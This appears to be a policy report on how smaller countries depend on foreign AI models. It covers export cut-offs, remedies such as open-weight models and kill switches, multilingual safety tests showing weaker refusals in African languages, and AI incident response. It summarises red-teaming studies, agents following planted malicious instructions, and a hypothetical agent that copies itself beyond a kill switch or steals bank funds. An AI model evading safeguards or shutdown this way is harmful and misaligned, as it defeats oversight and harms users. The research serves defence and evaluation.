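The legal basis for the directive is uncertain. Mayer Brown, an American law firm, calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department issued opinions advising that using software over the internet is not an export, and those opinions remain on its website. A bill in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it may not have that authority now. A court could therefore rule against a similar order, but perhaps only after the order had caused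 harm.

Officials have not ruled out using such letters again. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reports that, in his view, companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A private letter that takes effect the same evening gives foreign governments little chance to prepare, unlike a rule that officials publish and debate in advance.

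The episode also showed that a frontier model's developer and its home government can decide how to correct the model for users abroad. To get Fable 5 released, Anthropic trained a stricter filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests, which an older model then answers. Anthropic worked out this compromise with American officials, and it also applied to programmers in Nairobi and São Paulo. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the original safeguards before launch, but Anthropic names no other foreign government that did. Anthropic has since promised American agencies earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

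This arrangement may still make foreign users safer, since the American government has good testers and a strong interest in preventing cyberattacks. But those testers have less reason to look for a fault that appears only in Swahili or in a Peruvian tax form.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

Whether a withdrawal matters depends on what a country could use instead. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, call the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". They combine it with the speed of progress to get four scenarios:

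| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In the Chokepoint World scenario, one or a few companies pull far ahead. They prevent distillation, in which rivals copy a model by training a weaker one on its answers, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington is then able to reserve the best systems for itself and perhaps a few allies, and has reason to do so. In Tiered Access, the best systems are also hard to replace, but slower progress gives other governments more time to bargain for them or catch up.

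When frontier models are only slightly better than the alternatives, a country that loses access to one can switch to another with little loss of quality. It gains most by using AI well, as the World Bank recommends. If AI progress is fast, it also has to reorganise its businesses and public services quickly, or fall behind countries that do.

The scenarios are about access and power, so they leave out a trade-off. A small premium protects a country from being cut off, but it also lets criminals soon get abilities close to those of the best models. A large premium limits those abilities to fewer people but makes everyone else dependent on those who have them. A country that fears cyberattacks more than losing access might reasonably prefer Tiered Access to a world in which everyone can download the best hacking tools.

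By the latest measurements, closed models have a fairly small lead over open-weight ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

But a short delay can mean a large gap in ability when progress is fast. If the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, a model three months behind can complete tasks about 60% to 75% as long as the leader's. If hacking ability grew at the same pace, a model six and a half months behind could manage tasks only a third to a half as long. An open-weight substitute would then be good enough for most office work but a poor replacement for Mythos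 5 in defending a power grid.

### Comparing the remedies

Governments and researchers have proposed several ways to reduce dependence. Most of them help with only some of the three dangers:

| Remedy | Proposed by | Protects against withdrawal | Limits shared faults | Allows inspection and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | UN panel, World Bank | Yes, once downloaded | Only if users choose different models | Yes, with skilled engineers |
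| Several suppliers | World Bank | Yes, if they answer to different governments | Partly | No |
| Pooled frontier project | Some governments and researchers | Yes, for members that control it | Slightly, by adding one more model | Yes, for members |
| Supply-chain leverage | Winter-Levy and co-authors | Makes it less likely | No | Only if traded for testing rights |
| Computing-for-access deals | AI companies and host governments | Makes it less likely | No | Only if the contract includes it |

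#### Open-weight models

Nobody can take away an open-weight model that a country has already downloaded and runs on its own computers. Local engineers can test it as much as they like and retrain it on local data. Open-weight models are therefore the only remedy that both protects a country from losing access and lets it correct a model's faults, at a price many countries could pay.

Running a large model is still expensive. A model with a trillion parameters, such as Mistral's Large 4, takes up about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter. That requires a server with at least eight top-end AI chips, which costs several hundred thousand dollars, plus electricity and staff. A bank or ministry could afford this, but a rural clinic would need one of the small models that run on a phone. A country that rents the server from an American cloud company again risks having its access withdrawn.

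The main safety drawback of open-weight models is that anyone can download them. A user can strip out a model's safeguards, and the developer can't see how the model is then used. When people misuse a closed model, the company may notice and close their accounts, as OpenAI did with the group that posted comments before Ghana's election. No company can cut off a criminal who runs a copy on their own computer. The developer also can't recall a faulty open-weight model. It can publish a corrected version, but each user has to install it, and many organisations are slow to install even ordinary security updates.

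These harms can also fall on countries that don't use open models. Malawi could refuse to use Kimi and still be attacked by someone who had removed Kimi's safeguards. Once a developer has published a model, Malawi adds little risk by using it and gains a fallback. The developer's decision to publish affects the risk of misuse more than Malawi's decision to use the model.

The supply of new open models is also vulnerable. Most leading open models come from Chinese companies, which have partly relied on American chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026)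 cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips in these data centres.

If Moonshot released a model every twelve months instead of every six, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Countries that use Kimi as a fallback would be about three months further behind, even though the rule isn't aimed at them. Other companies might fill the gap, and Moonshot might find other chips. The rule could also slow the spread of dangerous abilities, so whether it helps or harms a country like Kenya depends on whether the spread of those abilities is a greater danger there than falling further behind.

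#### African developers' choice

African developers already have to choose between American and Chinese models. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used the Chinese company DeepSeek's models two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft, a competitor, has no obvious reason to exaggerate DeepSeek's success. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, which matters where a monthly subscription to an American one costs a large share of a worker's pay.

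Some developers build their own models on top of Chinese ones. Sunbird AI, a non-profit in Uganda, made its Sunflower models by retraining Qwen 3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to understand Ugandan languages. Alibaba can't take back the version Sunbird downloaded, but it could stop publishing new ones, and it has already kept some of its strongest models closed.

Whether a model is downloaded or used online matters more here than its developer's nationality. Someone who uses DeepSeek's own service sends data to a Chinese company, and that company or its government could end the service, so they are no safer in these respects than a ChatGPT user. Someone who downloads the weights avoids both problems but becomes responsible for security, which can be a heavy burden. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents running on a DeepSeek model were on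 average 12 times as likely as agents on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which wants American AI to win, and DeepSeek has since released newer models, so a bank in Lagos would need to run its own test before relying on this result.

A developer who distrusts Chinese companies can download an American model such as Ergo. Raschka calculates that this adds about three months of delay, which is a small drawback for many uses. It might be sensible to use a closed American model for the hardest work and keep a downloaded model ready to take over. Developers would need to practice the switch regularly, because a system built around one model often needs new instructions and new tests before another can replace it.

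#### Several suppliers

Buying from several suppliers, as the World Bank advises, gives little more protection against a cut-off than buying from one if they all answer to the same government. At the end of June, a government that had contracts with both Anthropic and OpenAI would have been unable to get either company's newest model. A mix of American, Chinese and French models would be safer, but each needs separate staff training, contracts and security checks.

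Using different models may also prevent fewer shared faults than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of many models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In the earlier example, ten agencies with ten different models would therefore face a risk between the 1% and 5% cases. A second supplier still helps when the first one's servers go down.

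#### Pooled and national projects

Some people want countries without frontier developers to build a frontier model together. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. That is roughly Kenya's annual economic output, but only about a sixth of what the largest American AI companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026. Germany, Japan, Britain, France, Canada and South Korea could pay the yearly cost with about 0.6% of their combined output.

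Nobody has committed money on that scale. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, announced a fund for large AI computing centres. It was worth €20 billion, about 5% of Leicht's figure.

Besides money, the project would need American-designed chips, at least at first, and the US government could refuse to license them. Members would also have to agree on who decides when a model is safe to release. If the computers were all in France, a future French government could cut off the other members much as Washington cut off Europe. People who fear a race to superintelligence would see a new competitor as a further danger, even if its owners were more cautious than those of existing developers.

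A national model, such as the United Arab Emirates' Falcon, costs less if a country doesn't try to match frontier models. It can keep basic services running if access to foreign models is cut off, and it may handle local languages better. But it can't replace the best model for finding software flaws, so it protects a country's routine work much better than its security.

#### Supply-chain leverage and computing deals

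Winter-Levy and his co-authors think that control over part of the AI supply chain is valuable in almost every future. A country that makes something American developers can't do without gives Washington a reason not to cut it off. The Netherlands and South Korea already have such leverage, but building it takes decades. Winter-Levy and his co-authors cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors, which began in the early 1980s. The leverage works best as a threat that is never carried out, because a country that withholds its machines or memory chips loses sales and invites retaliation.

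A country without such an industry could instead offer electricity and land, hosting data centres for an AI company in return for a guaranteed share of the computing power or continued access to the company's models. In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers to help governments build data centres at home while they invest in the company's wider network. The United Arab Emirates was the first partner.

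Such a deal gives the company something to lose, but it doesn't bind the US government, which could still order the company to stop serving foreigners, as it did in June. Contracts could require the company to keep an approved model running locally during a dispute, but an American firm would probably obey an American order before a foreign contract. A large data centre can also strain a small country's electricity supply. One that draws a gigawatt would need power equal to nearly half of Kenya's peak demand. Since Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, host countries also have to consider that these sites may become military targets.

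Poor countries have little to offer in either kind of bargain. They could negotiate as a group or ask richer allies to include them, but for most of them, running a downloaded model on a shared regional server is a more realistic way to protect themselves.

### The kill switch as a condition of sale

The June directive let the US government stop a model abroad. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants buyers to have a kill switch as a condition of sale, which would let Barbados stop a model at home.

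In simple cases a buyer can already shut off a model. A ministry, for example, can cancel its account or block the connection to a chatbot. An off switch becomes important when a model runs inside many systems, perhaps through a local company that never told its customers which model it uses. A useful contract would require the seller to list every place where the model can act, and to let the buyer withdraw all the model's passwords and permissions at once. If an AI agent began sending pension payments to the wrong people, officials could then stop it in minutes without waiting for a developer in California to respond. A national switch would also help when many systems share the same fault.

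The switch has clear limits, however:

- It can't stop an attacker abroad who uses the same model against Barbadian computers, because the attacker is not Barbados's customer.
- It can't stop an open-weight model that someone has downloaded.
- It might not stop an agent that had already copied itself or its passwords to computers elsewhere.
- It can't restore a model that the supplier has withdrawn.

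Shutting off a model also interrupts the service that relies on it, so officials need to know when that is the smaller harm. Suppose a day without the payment system costs $1 million, and letting a faulty model run that day would cost $20 million. Officials should shut off the model if they think the chance of a real fault is above 5%. A country that can't inspect the model will struggle to tell a 1% chance from a 10% one, so it may shut down a working system or leave a faulty one running.

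The shutdown switch could itself become a target, since anyone who stole the credentials could halt every bank and ministry that used the model. Requiring two officials to approve a shutdown would make this harder, but it would also slow the response in a real emergency.

Mottley's demand is still reasonable. A supplier could easily accept it for systems that handle money, electricity or medical care, and the buyer would gain some control over malfunctions in its own territory. But the switch is safe to use only if something else can take over, such as a second model or staff who still know how to make the payments by hand.

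## Do safeguards hold in local languages?

A country that depends on a foreign model also depends on that model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse or block harmful requests. Developers build and test these mostly in English. In 2026 tests, the strongest models were nearly as safe in African languages as in English, but cheaper and smaller models were often much worse. Some models seemed safe only because they didn't understand the question.

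People speak more than 7,000 languages, but according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, developers build and test models for only a small fraction of them. The panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages now have the "social, digital and data foundations" that developers would need to include them properly.

### Why safeguards weaken outside English

In the panel's example, a scam in East Africa uses mobile money, which lets people send cash by phone. Safeguards can fail when someone asks a chatbot in Swahili to write text messages that would trick people into sending money.

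A model has to understand a request to refuse it for the right reason. Models learn a language from large amounts of text, but low-resource languages have little machine-readable text. Over 6,000 living languages lack support on mainstream devices, browsers and apps, according to Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization?*, so their speakers can't easily produce the missing text online. Swahili is better resourced than most. Amharic, the most widely used language of government in Ethiopia, also has its own script, which models split into many more pieces than Latin letters. Using AI in a low-resource language can cost up to five times as much as in English, according to the UN Development Programme's *Building Safer AI for All Languages*.

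The model must also have learned to refuse harmful requests. Developers train it on examples of such requests with good refusals, ask people to rate its answers, and hire testers to look for failures. Most of this material is in English. Some of the training carries over to other languages because models link words with the same meaning, but a model can understand a harmful request in Swahili and still fail to refuse it, even if it would refuse the same request in English.

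Many services add a filter, a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested filters in ten African languages, using a roughly even mix of harmful and harmless requests. They scored each filter out of 100, penalising both missed harm and false alarms. Nearly half the filters scored 53 or less, about what guessing would achieve. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly let harmful requests through, while most of the others blocked too many harmless ones. In the mobile-money example, a permissive filter helps the scammer, and an overcautious one might block a bank trying to warn its customers.

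A developer could discover these failures by testing in Swahili, but a translated American test may contain nothing about mobile money. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) took a standard list of 100 harmful English requests, had people translate it, and made a second version with African places, institutions and situations. In Swahili, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to none of the 100 translated requests but to 11 of the 100 adapted ones. In English, the same change raised its harmful answers from 1 to 7. The adapted requests were more detailed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that much of the problem comes from unfamiliar local harms, whatever the language.

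Even a good set of requests can give the wrong result if the grader mislabels the answers. Reading thousands of answers is slow, so researchers usually have another AI model grade them. Akinode and colleagues asked three native speakers per language to label 1,500 answers in total, then compared their majority label with that of the grader, GPT-4.1. The two matched 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. Newer graders from Google and Anthropic did only slightly better on average.

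### What the tests found

In 2023, GPT-4 answered nearly 80% of harmful requests in at least one of several low-resource languages. That same year, *All Languages Matter* introduced the first safety test to cover many languages. Developers have since replaced the models tested in those studies.

#### The joint government test

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. AI safety institutes and other government offices from the European Union and eight countries, including Kenya, ran the test. The full set had 699 requests per language, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions. People judged whether each answer was safe and relevant.

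On average, Vij and colleagues found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but they don't reveal which model was which. Results in every language were within about 10% to 15% of those in English. Both models were weakest against attempts to override their instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of these attempts. English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, one model scored about 8 percentage points lower in English than in its best language, and the other about 14 points lower.

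Japanese and Korean have plenty of training text, so scarcity can't fully explain these results. *MSTS* (2025), a safety test for models that read images, suggests that developers may give some languages lower priority, which fits the Japanese and Korean results. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since the two models' results in Swahili differed by up to 31 points.

The test was mainly a trial of methods. Most of its results come from a single run with few annotators, and both models date from 2024, so it is weak evidence about today's frontier models.

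#### Seven African languages

Akinode and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in seven African languages. The main results average 16 models over 543 harmful requests per language, leaving out Xhosa because some of its results were missing:

| Answer to a harmful request | English | Six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 78.1% | 62.7% |
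| Off-target or garbled | 6.1% | 20.1% |
| Harmful | 15.8% | 17.2% |

Refusals fell by about 15 points, but harmful answers rose by only 1.4 points because the models misunderstood requests more often. Counting every missing refusal as a harmful answer would greatly exaggerate that increase.

On the other hand, the AI grader may have missed many harmful answers. For five of the models, it labelled about 18% of answers in the six African languages harmful on average, whereas native speakers labelled 33% harmful. But the native speakers saw 50 requests per language instead of 543, and those 50 may have been harder. The human check also didn't include English. If the grader was more accurate in English, the true gap is wider than the table shows.

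#### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

Human graders produced all the results in Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*. The researchers wrote or adapted 400 harmful requests for Nigeria, covering subjects such as ethnic insults and election lies. They put them to six older models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that mixes English with Nigerian languages. Native speakers recorded whether each answer was harmful and whether the model had understood the request:

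| Model | Harmful in English | Harmful in Yoruba | Harmful in Pidgin | Understood in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 8% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 28% |

Each figure is based on about 120 answers, so the 41% for GPT-4o mini could easily be 9 points too high or too low. But that model refused 47% of the requests in English and 1% in Yoruba, a difference too large to be due to chance.

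A model can appear safe in a language because it understands the language poorly. Qwen3 gave harmful answers to only 1% of Yoruba requests, but it understood only 8% of them. In Pidgin, it understood 87% of requests, and its rate of harmful answers was 28%. Gemini did well in all three languages, so a model can understand Yoruba and still be fairly safe. But a developer that improves a model's Yoruba without training it to refuse in Yoruba may make it more dangerous. Akinode and colleagues saw a similar change between two versions of Grok on locally written Amharic requests, where off-target answers fell from 50% to 27% and harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%.

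Training a model on a language isn't enough either. Aya 101's training covered 101 languages, including Yoruba, yet the model understood few Yoruba requests and had the highest rate of harmful answers in English.

#### South Asian languages and Caribbean creoles

There is little evidence for South Asia, where about two billion people live. Telugu, which more than 80 million people speak, was the only South Asian language in the joint government test. Human and AI graders disagreed on 15% of the Telugu answers, more than in any other language except Japanese (18.9%). One model, asked in Telugu about a person's parents, switched to English and described an American film star. The 2023 test has 2,800 requests each in Hindi and Bengali, according to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), but its first results are for models from 2023.

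The UN panel's November brief warns that models can be less safe in Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica. *Mind your language*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, describes chatbots struggling with the creoles of Haiti and the French Caribbean, but it concerns the quality of answers rather than safety. The Nigerian Pidgin results are only a rough guide to Haitian Creole, because Pidgin takes many of its words from English, the language models handle best.

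### Harmful answers per 100,000 requests

Small percentages become large numbers when many people use a model. Suppose people send it 100,000 harmful requests in English and 100,000 in a local language. The figures are invented, but the refusal rates are within the range of the 2026 tests or slightly better:

| | English | Local language |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 95,000 | 85,000 |
| Off-target or garbled | 1,000 | 7,000 |
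| Harmful | 4,000 | 8,000 |

The model gives 4,000 more harmful answers in the local language. If a tester counted every answer except refusals as harmful, the totals would be 5,000 and 15,000, and the gap would appear to be 10,000.

Now suppose an AI grader makes no mistakes in English but does in the local language. It might miss harmful answers, flag harmless ones, or do both:

| Grader's mistakes in the local language | Harmful answers it reports | Apparent gap |
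|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Misses half the harmful answers | 4,000 | 0 |
| Flags 5% of the harmless answers | 12,600 | 8,600 |
| Makes both mistakes | 8,600 | 4,600 |

A grader that misses half the harmful answers hides the gap completely. One that wrongly flags 5% of the 92,000 harmless answers adds 4,600 to the count, which more than doubles the gap. A grader that makes both mistakes reports a total close to the true one even though more than half of the answers it flags are harmless, so a believable total doesn't prove that a grader works.

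Native speakers can measure both kinds of mistake by labelling a random sample of answers. The tester can then correct the total:

true harmful rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the grader that makes both mistakes, this gives (8.6% − 5%) ÷ (50% − 5%) = 8%, which is the correct rate. The correction's accuracy depends on the sample that people label. If they label 50 answers and find four harmful ones, they can't tell whether the grader detects half or nine-tenths of harmful answers.

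### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

The gap has narrowed for the strongest models. Akinode and colleagues tested several generations of the same model families on the same requests:

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.3% | 17.8% | 39.9% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 60.7% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
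| GPT-5.2 | 90.7% | 83.1% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 53.6% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 79.9% | 10.9% | 7.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.0% | 43.4% | 13.9% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 83.0% | 61.1% | 11.4% | 18.5% |

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, the difference in refusal rates between English and African languages shrank from 38.5 points to 7.6. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, harmful answers became much less common in both, and the difference halved from 7 points to 3.5. The relative difference didn't shrink, since GPT-4o gave about 1.4 times as many harmful answers in African languages as in English, and GPT-5.2 gave 1.6 times as many.

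The comparison may slightly understate GPT-5.2's gap. When Akinode and colleagues collected locally written requests in English, they dropped those that GPT-5.2 refused too easily, which probably raised its rate of harmful answers more in English than in other languages.

Azime and colleagues tested later models on their ten African languages. Another AI model scored each answer to harmful and harmless requests from 0 to 100 for how well it handled safety. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 in the African languages and 98.8 in English. The grader, also an OpenAI model, may have favoured Luna, but the gap between its two scores is small. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.7 in the African languages and 87.8 in English.

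Small models have improved much less. Qwen3.5 4B, which is small enough for a phone, scored 36.0 in African languages and 78.0 in English. A version that researchers trained further on African languages scored 50.6 in those languages, but its English score fell to 70.0. These results weaken the case for the World Bank's advice to rely on small models, because their safeguards may barely work in the languages most of their users speak. However, small models are less capable, so their harmful answers are less likely to contribute to a catastrophe.

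The same problem can affect closed models. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, gave harmful answers to about a third of requests in African languages, over four times the rate of the larger Opus 4.8. Customers with little money are the most likely to choose the cheaper model.

### Who is harmed by a gap

Weak safeguards in Yoruba can endanger people who don't speak it. Anyone can use a translation service, so if a model helps with a cyberattack when asked in Yoruba, someone in Oslo can get that help too, and the victims could be anywhere. On this view, developers have good reason to close gaps in any language. A way around one model's safeguards led to Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026, and no developer wants weak safeguards in an untested language to lead to another.

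This argument is strongest for the most serious kinds of misuse, but even then, a garbled answer does little to help someone build a weapon. The greatest danger probably comes from languages in which a model can answer competently but doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests.

Developers can serve their own interest in preventing misuse without serving local speakers well. A company could translate every request into English and block anything about weapons or hacking. This would protect the world from the worst misuse, but it wouldn't improve the company's answers in Yoruba. The company could also make its filters stricter in languages it handles poorly, which would cost it little but deprive local speakers of many useful answers.

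People who think the harm is mainly local point to ordinary mistakes. If a chatbot gives a mother in Ibadan the wrong dose of medicine in Yoruba, nobody in California is hurt. Likewise, the Tigrinya translation errors described earlier endanger only people who need Tigrinya. Schlaepfer (2026) argues in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap* that AI is both less useful and less safe for speakers of low-resource languages.

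Akinode and colleagues gave the models 100 harmless requests that sounded suspicious. Claude Opus 4.8 gave off-target answers to 16% in English and 39% in Yoruba, and DeepSeek 3.2 to 11% in English and 47% in Amharic. Because the requests sounded suspicious, the figures don't measure how often a model gets a normal question about medicine or land law wrong. They suggest that a model can be about as safe in one language as in another but much less useful, as Opus 4.8 was in Yoruba compared with English.

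Some deliberate misuse also stays local. A mobile-money scam in Swahili needs Swahili-speaking victims, and a lie about Yoruba or Igbo voters does most of its damage in Nigeria. Anyanwu and colleagues found that, across the six models they tested, requests for ethnic and other stereotypes in Pidgin produced harmful answers 44% of the time, the highest rate for any category in that language. Developers have less reason to fix these failures than to fix one that could help someone attack an American bank, and their staff are less likely to notice them.

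The shared-danger argument is therefore somewhat reassuring about weapons and cyberattacks, but much less so about fraud, incitement and bad advice. Weak safeguards against these last three harms make local speakers more vulnerable, and the developer may earn too little from their language to pay for better ones.

### What a credible national test would need

The Bridgetown summit took up the UN panel's advice that countries test models in their own languages. Azime and colleagues, including Samuel Segun, have now built a test set for ten African languages, a start on the 25 or more that Segun and colleagues proposed. The existing studies show fairly well what a government would need to test models properly in its own languages.

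To check the AI grader, at least three native speakers should judge each answer in a large enough sample, and someone should settle their disagreements. Anyanwu and colleagues used two annotators per language and a third person for disputes, and changed 341 scores as a result. Some annotators should also know local law. In the joint test, Canada's institute judged Cantonese answers by Canadian rules. One request was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had already expired in Canada.

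Local people should write many of the test requests, because translated requests can miss failures. GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on translated Swahili requests but failed on some of the adapted ones. The test also needs harmless requests, or a model could get full marks by refusing everything. A government would need about 550 harmful requests in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 4% and 8% in the invented example. It should keep some of the requests secret so that developers can't train a model to pass the test.

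**Access.** Testers need access to the service people actually use, including its filters, and need to repeat their tests whenever the developer updates it. Akinode and colleagues lost part of their results because xAI withdrew Grok-3 and Grok-4 during the study. Kenya had even less control in the joint test, where Singapore ran the Swahili test on its own platform and Kenyan staff labelled the answers and wrote the Swahili analysis. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that Kenya didn't choose the models or define the measures, and had no documented right to repeat the test. A government needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model, and could make that cooperation a condition of buying the model for public services.

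Hiring native speakers to test safeguards costs little. Akinode and colleagues paid freelancers $0.50 for each request they translated and corrected, and $0.20 for each answer they judged. At those rates, a test with 1,000 requests in one language would cost $500 to prepare, and having three people judge the answers of five models would cost another $3,000. The same test in 25 languages would cost $87,500. Writing requests from scratch would cost more, as would hiring doctors or lawyers to check specialist answers. A permanent team to run the tests would probably cost more than the annotators.

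A government that finds a gap in a model's safeguards can add its own filter without waiting for the developer to fix the gap. Azime and colleagues trained a filter with only 270 million parameters that did about as well on their African-language test as models up to 30 times larger. The test requests came from the same process as some of the training data, so the result probably overstates how well the filter works. A health ministry could use it to screen requests to a foreign model on its own advice service, but should test it on real questions first. The filter would not stop a scammer who uses the developer's app directly.

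## Who can detect, contain and recover from an AI incident

Safeguards sometimes fail, and some attackers use models whose safeguards they have removed. Someone then has to notice the attack, stop it and repair the damage. When the attack hits a small country, companies abroad hold much of the evidence and control some of the means of stopping it.

### A break-in at a bank in Barbados

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a small, locally owned bank in Barbados on a Friday evening. A criminal in another country has given it a goal, a rented server and one employee's stolen password. The agent starts sending customers' money to accounts the criminal controls.

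Barbados is fairly rich but has only about 280,000 people. In June 2026 it launched BiMPay, a national platform for instant payments (Alleyne, 2026, *PM hails BiMPay as step toward digital economy after first transaction*). Instant payments leave a bank almost no time to stop a fraudulent one. The country's financial regulators have found no measurable evidence that AI currently poses a systemic risk to its financial system (Joseph, 2026, *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds*). They want to monitor the sector's use of AI more closely, but that wouldn't reveal this attack, because the bank in the example may not use AI at all.

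The bank has the first evidence, such as a log-in at an odd hour and a string of payments to new accounts, but someone has to be looking for it. If the agent takes $20,000 an hour and a night shift notices after two hours, the bank loses $40,000. If nobody looks until eight on Monday morning, it loses more than $1.2 million. Thieves already exploit weekends. In February 2016, hackers sent fake payment orders from Bangladesh's central bank just before its weekend and stole $81 million. They had disabled the printer that would have shown the orders to staff. Most commercial banks in Barbados belong to larger foreign groups, which can monitor their networks from abroad, but a local lender or credit union has no parent company to do this.

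Once staff notice the theft, they may want to know which model the agent ran on. Their records show what the agent did on their computers, but probably don't identify the model. If the model is closed, its developer has the agent's account details and the instructions it was given. If the model is open-weight, the best evidence is on the rented server, which may be in a third country.

The developer might notice an incident first. The World Bank recounts that in 2025 a spying group used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies and got into a few of them. Anthropic discovered the campaign from its own records, closed the accounts and alerted victims. American companies can also see attacks across many countries at once. Amazon's researchers found that hackers had used widely available AI tools to breach 600 firewalls in dozens of countries, while a victim in one of those countries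 would have seen only the breach of its own firewall.

Barbadian police who want the developer's records on an account would usually have to ask the American authorities for legal assistance, which often takes months. Asking the developer to close the account is quicker, because it can do that without handing over any data. But a bank may not know whom to call, and the developer has to believe the request. A message from an unknown bank could itself be a fraud, so a call from an official whom the developer's security staff already know would probably get a faster response.

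The bank can cut off the attacking model's access without knowing which model it is. It can cancel the stolen password, disconnect the affected computers and stop outgoing payments. The operator of BiMPay could block payments from the bank, and the company that rents out the server could shut it down. These steps matter more than closing the criminal's account with the developer, since the criminal could open another account or switch to a downloaded model. But the bank's staff need permission to act, and an engineer who has to find a director on a Saturday before taking the payment system offline may lose several hours.

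Restoring the accounts could take far longer than stopping the agent. If it had been altering balances for three weeks before it stole anything, every backup from those weeks would contain false figures. Staff would have to go back to an older copy and check every payment since, or 210,000 if the bank handled 10,000 a day. Customers would need money for food before anyone compensated the bank. The World Bank now includes contingency financing in its work on digital security, so that money for recovery is available when an incident happens.

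The bank should also warn others, because an attack that worked once will probably work on another bank with the same software. But a bank that admits to a break-in may lose customers, and many victims keep quiet. *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*, a World Bank book, estimates that more than 40% of incidents go unreported. A national incident response team can help by sending the technical details, without the bank's name, to other banks and to teams in neighbouring countries.

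### Five hundred teams and six countries

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said before the Bridgetown summit that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues. He was citing the World Development Report 2026, but its two figures measure different things. The World Bank found that high-income countries host more than 500 teams, and that six low-income countries have at least one team in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association.

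About a quarter of low-income countries, six of 25, have an incident response team that belongs to FIRST. This may undercount the countries with a team, because a team can operate without joining. The World Bank cites similar figures from FIRST for Africa in 2024, when five of 22 countries in the west and centre and ten of 26 in the east and south had at least one working team. Even a country with a good team for its ministries can have nobody to help its hospitals, whereas most rich countries have a team for each critical sector, according to the World Bank.

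The World Bank classifies Barbados as a high-income country, so any team there belongs with the 500. Its difficulty is its small population. Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes about five staff. If they and their equipment cost $500,000 a year, the cost per person would be $1.80 in Barbados and 1.5 cents in Ghana.

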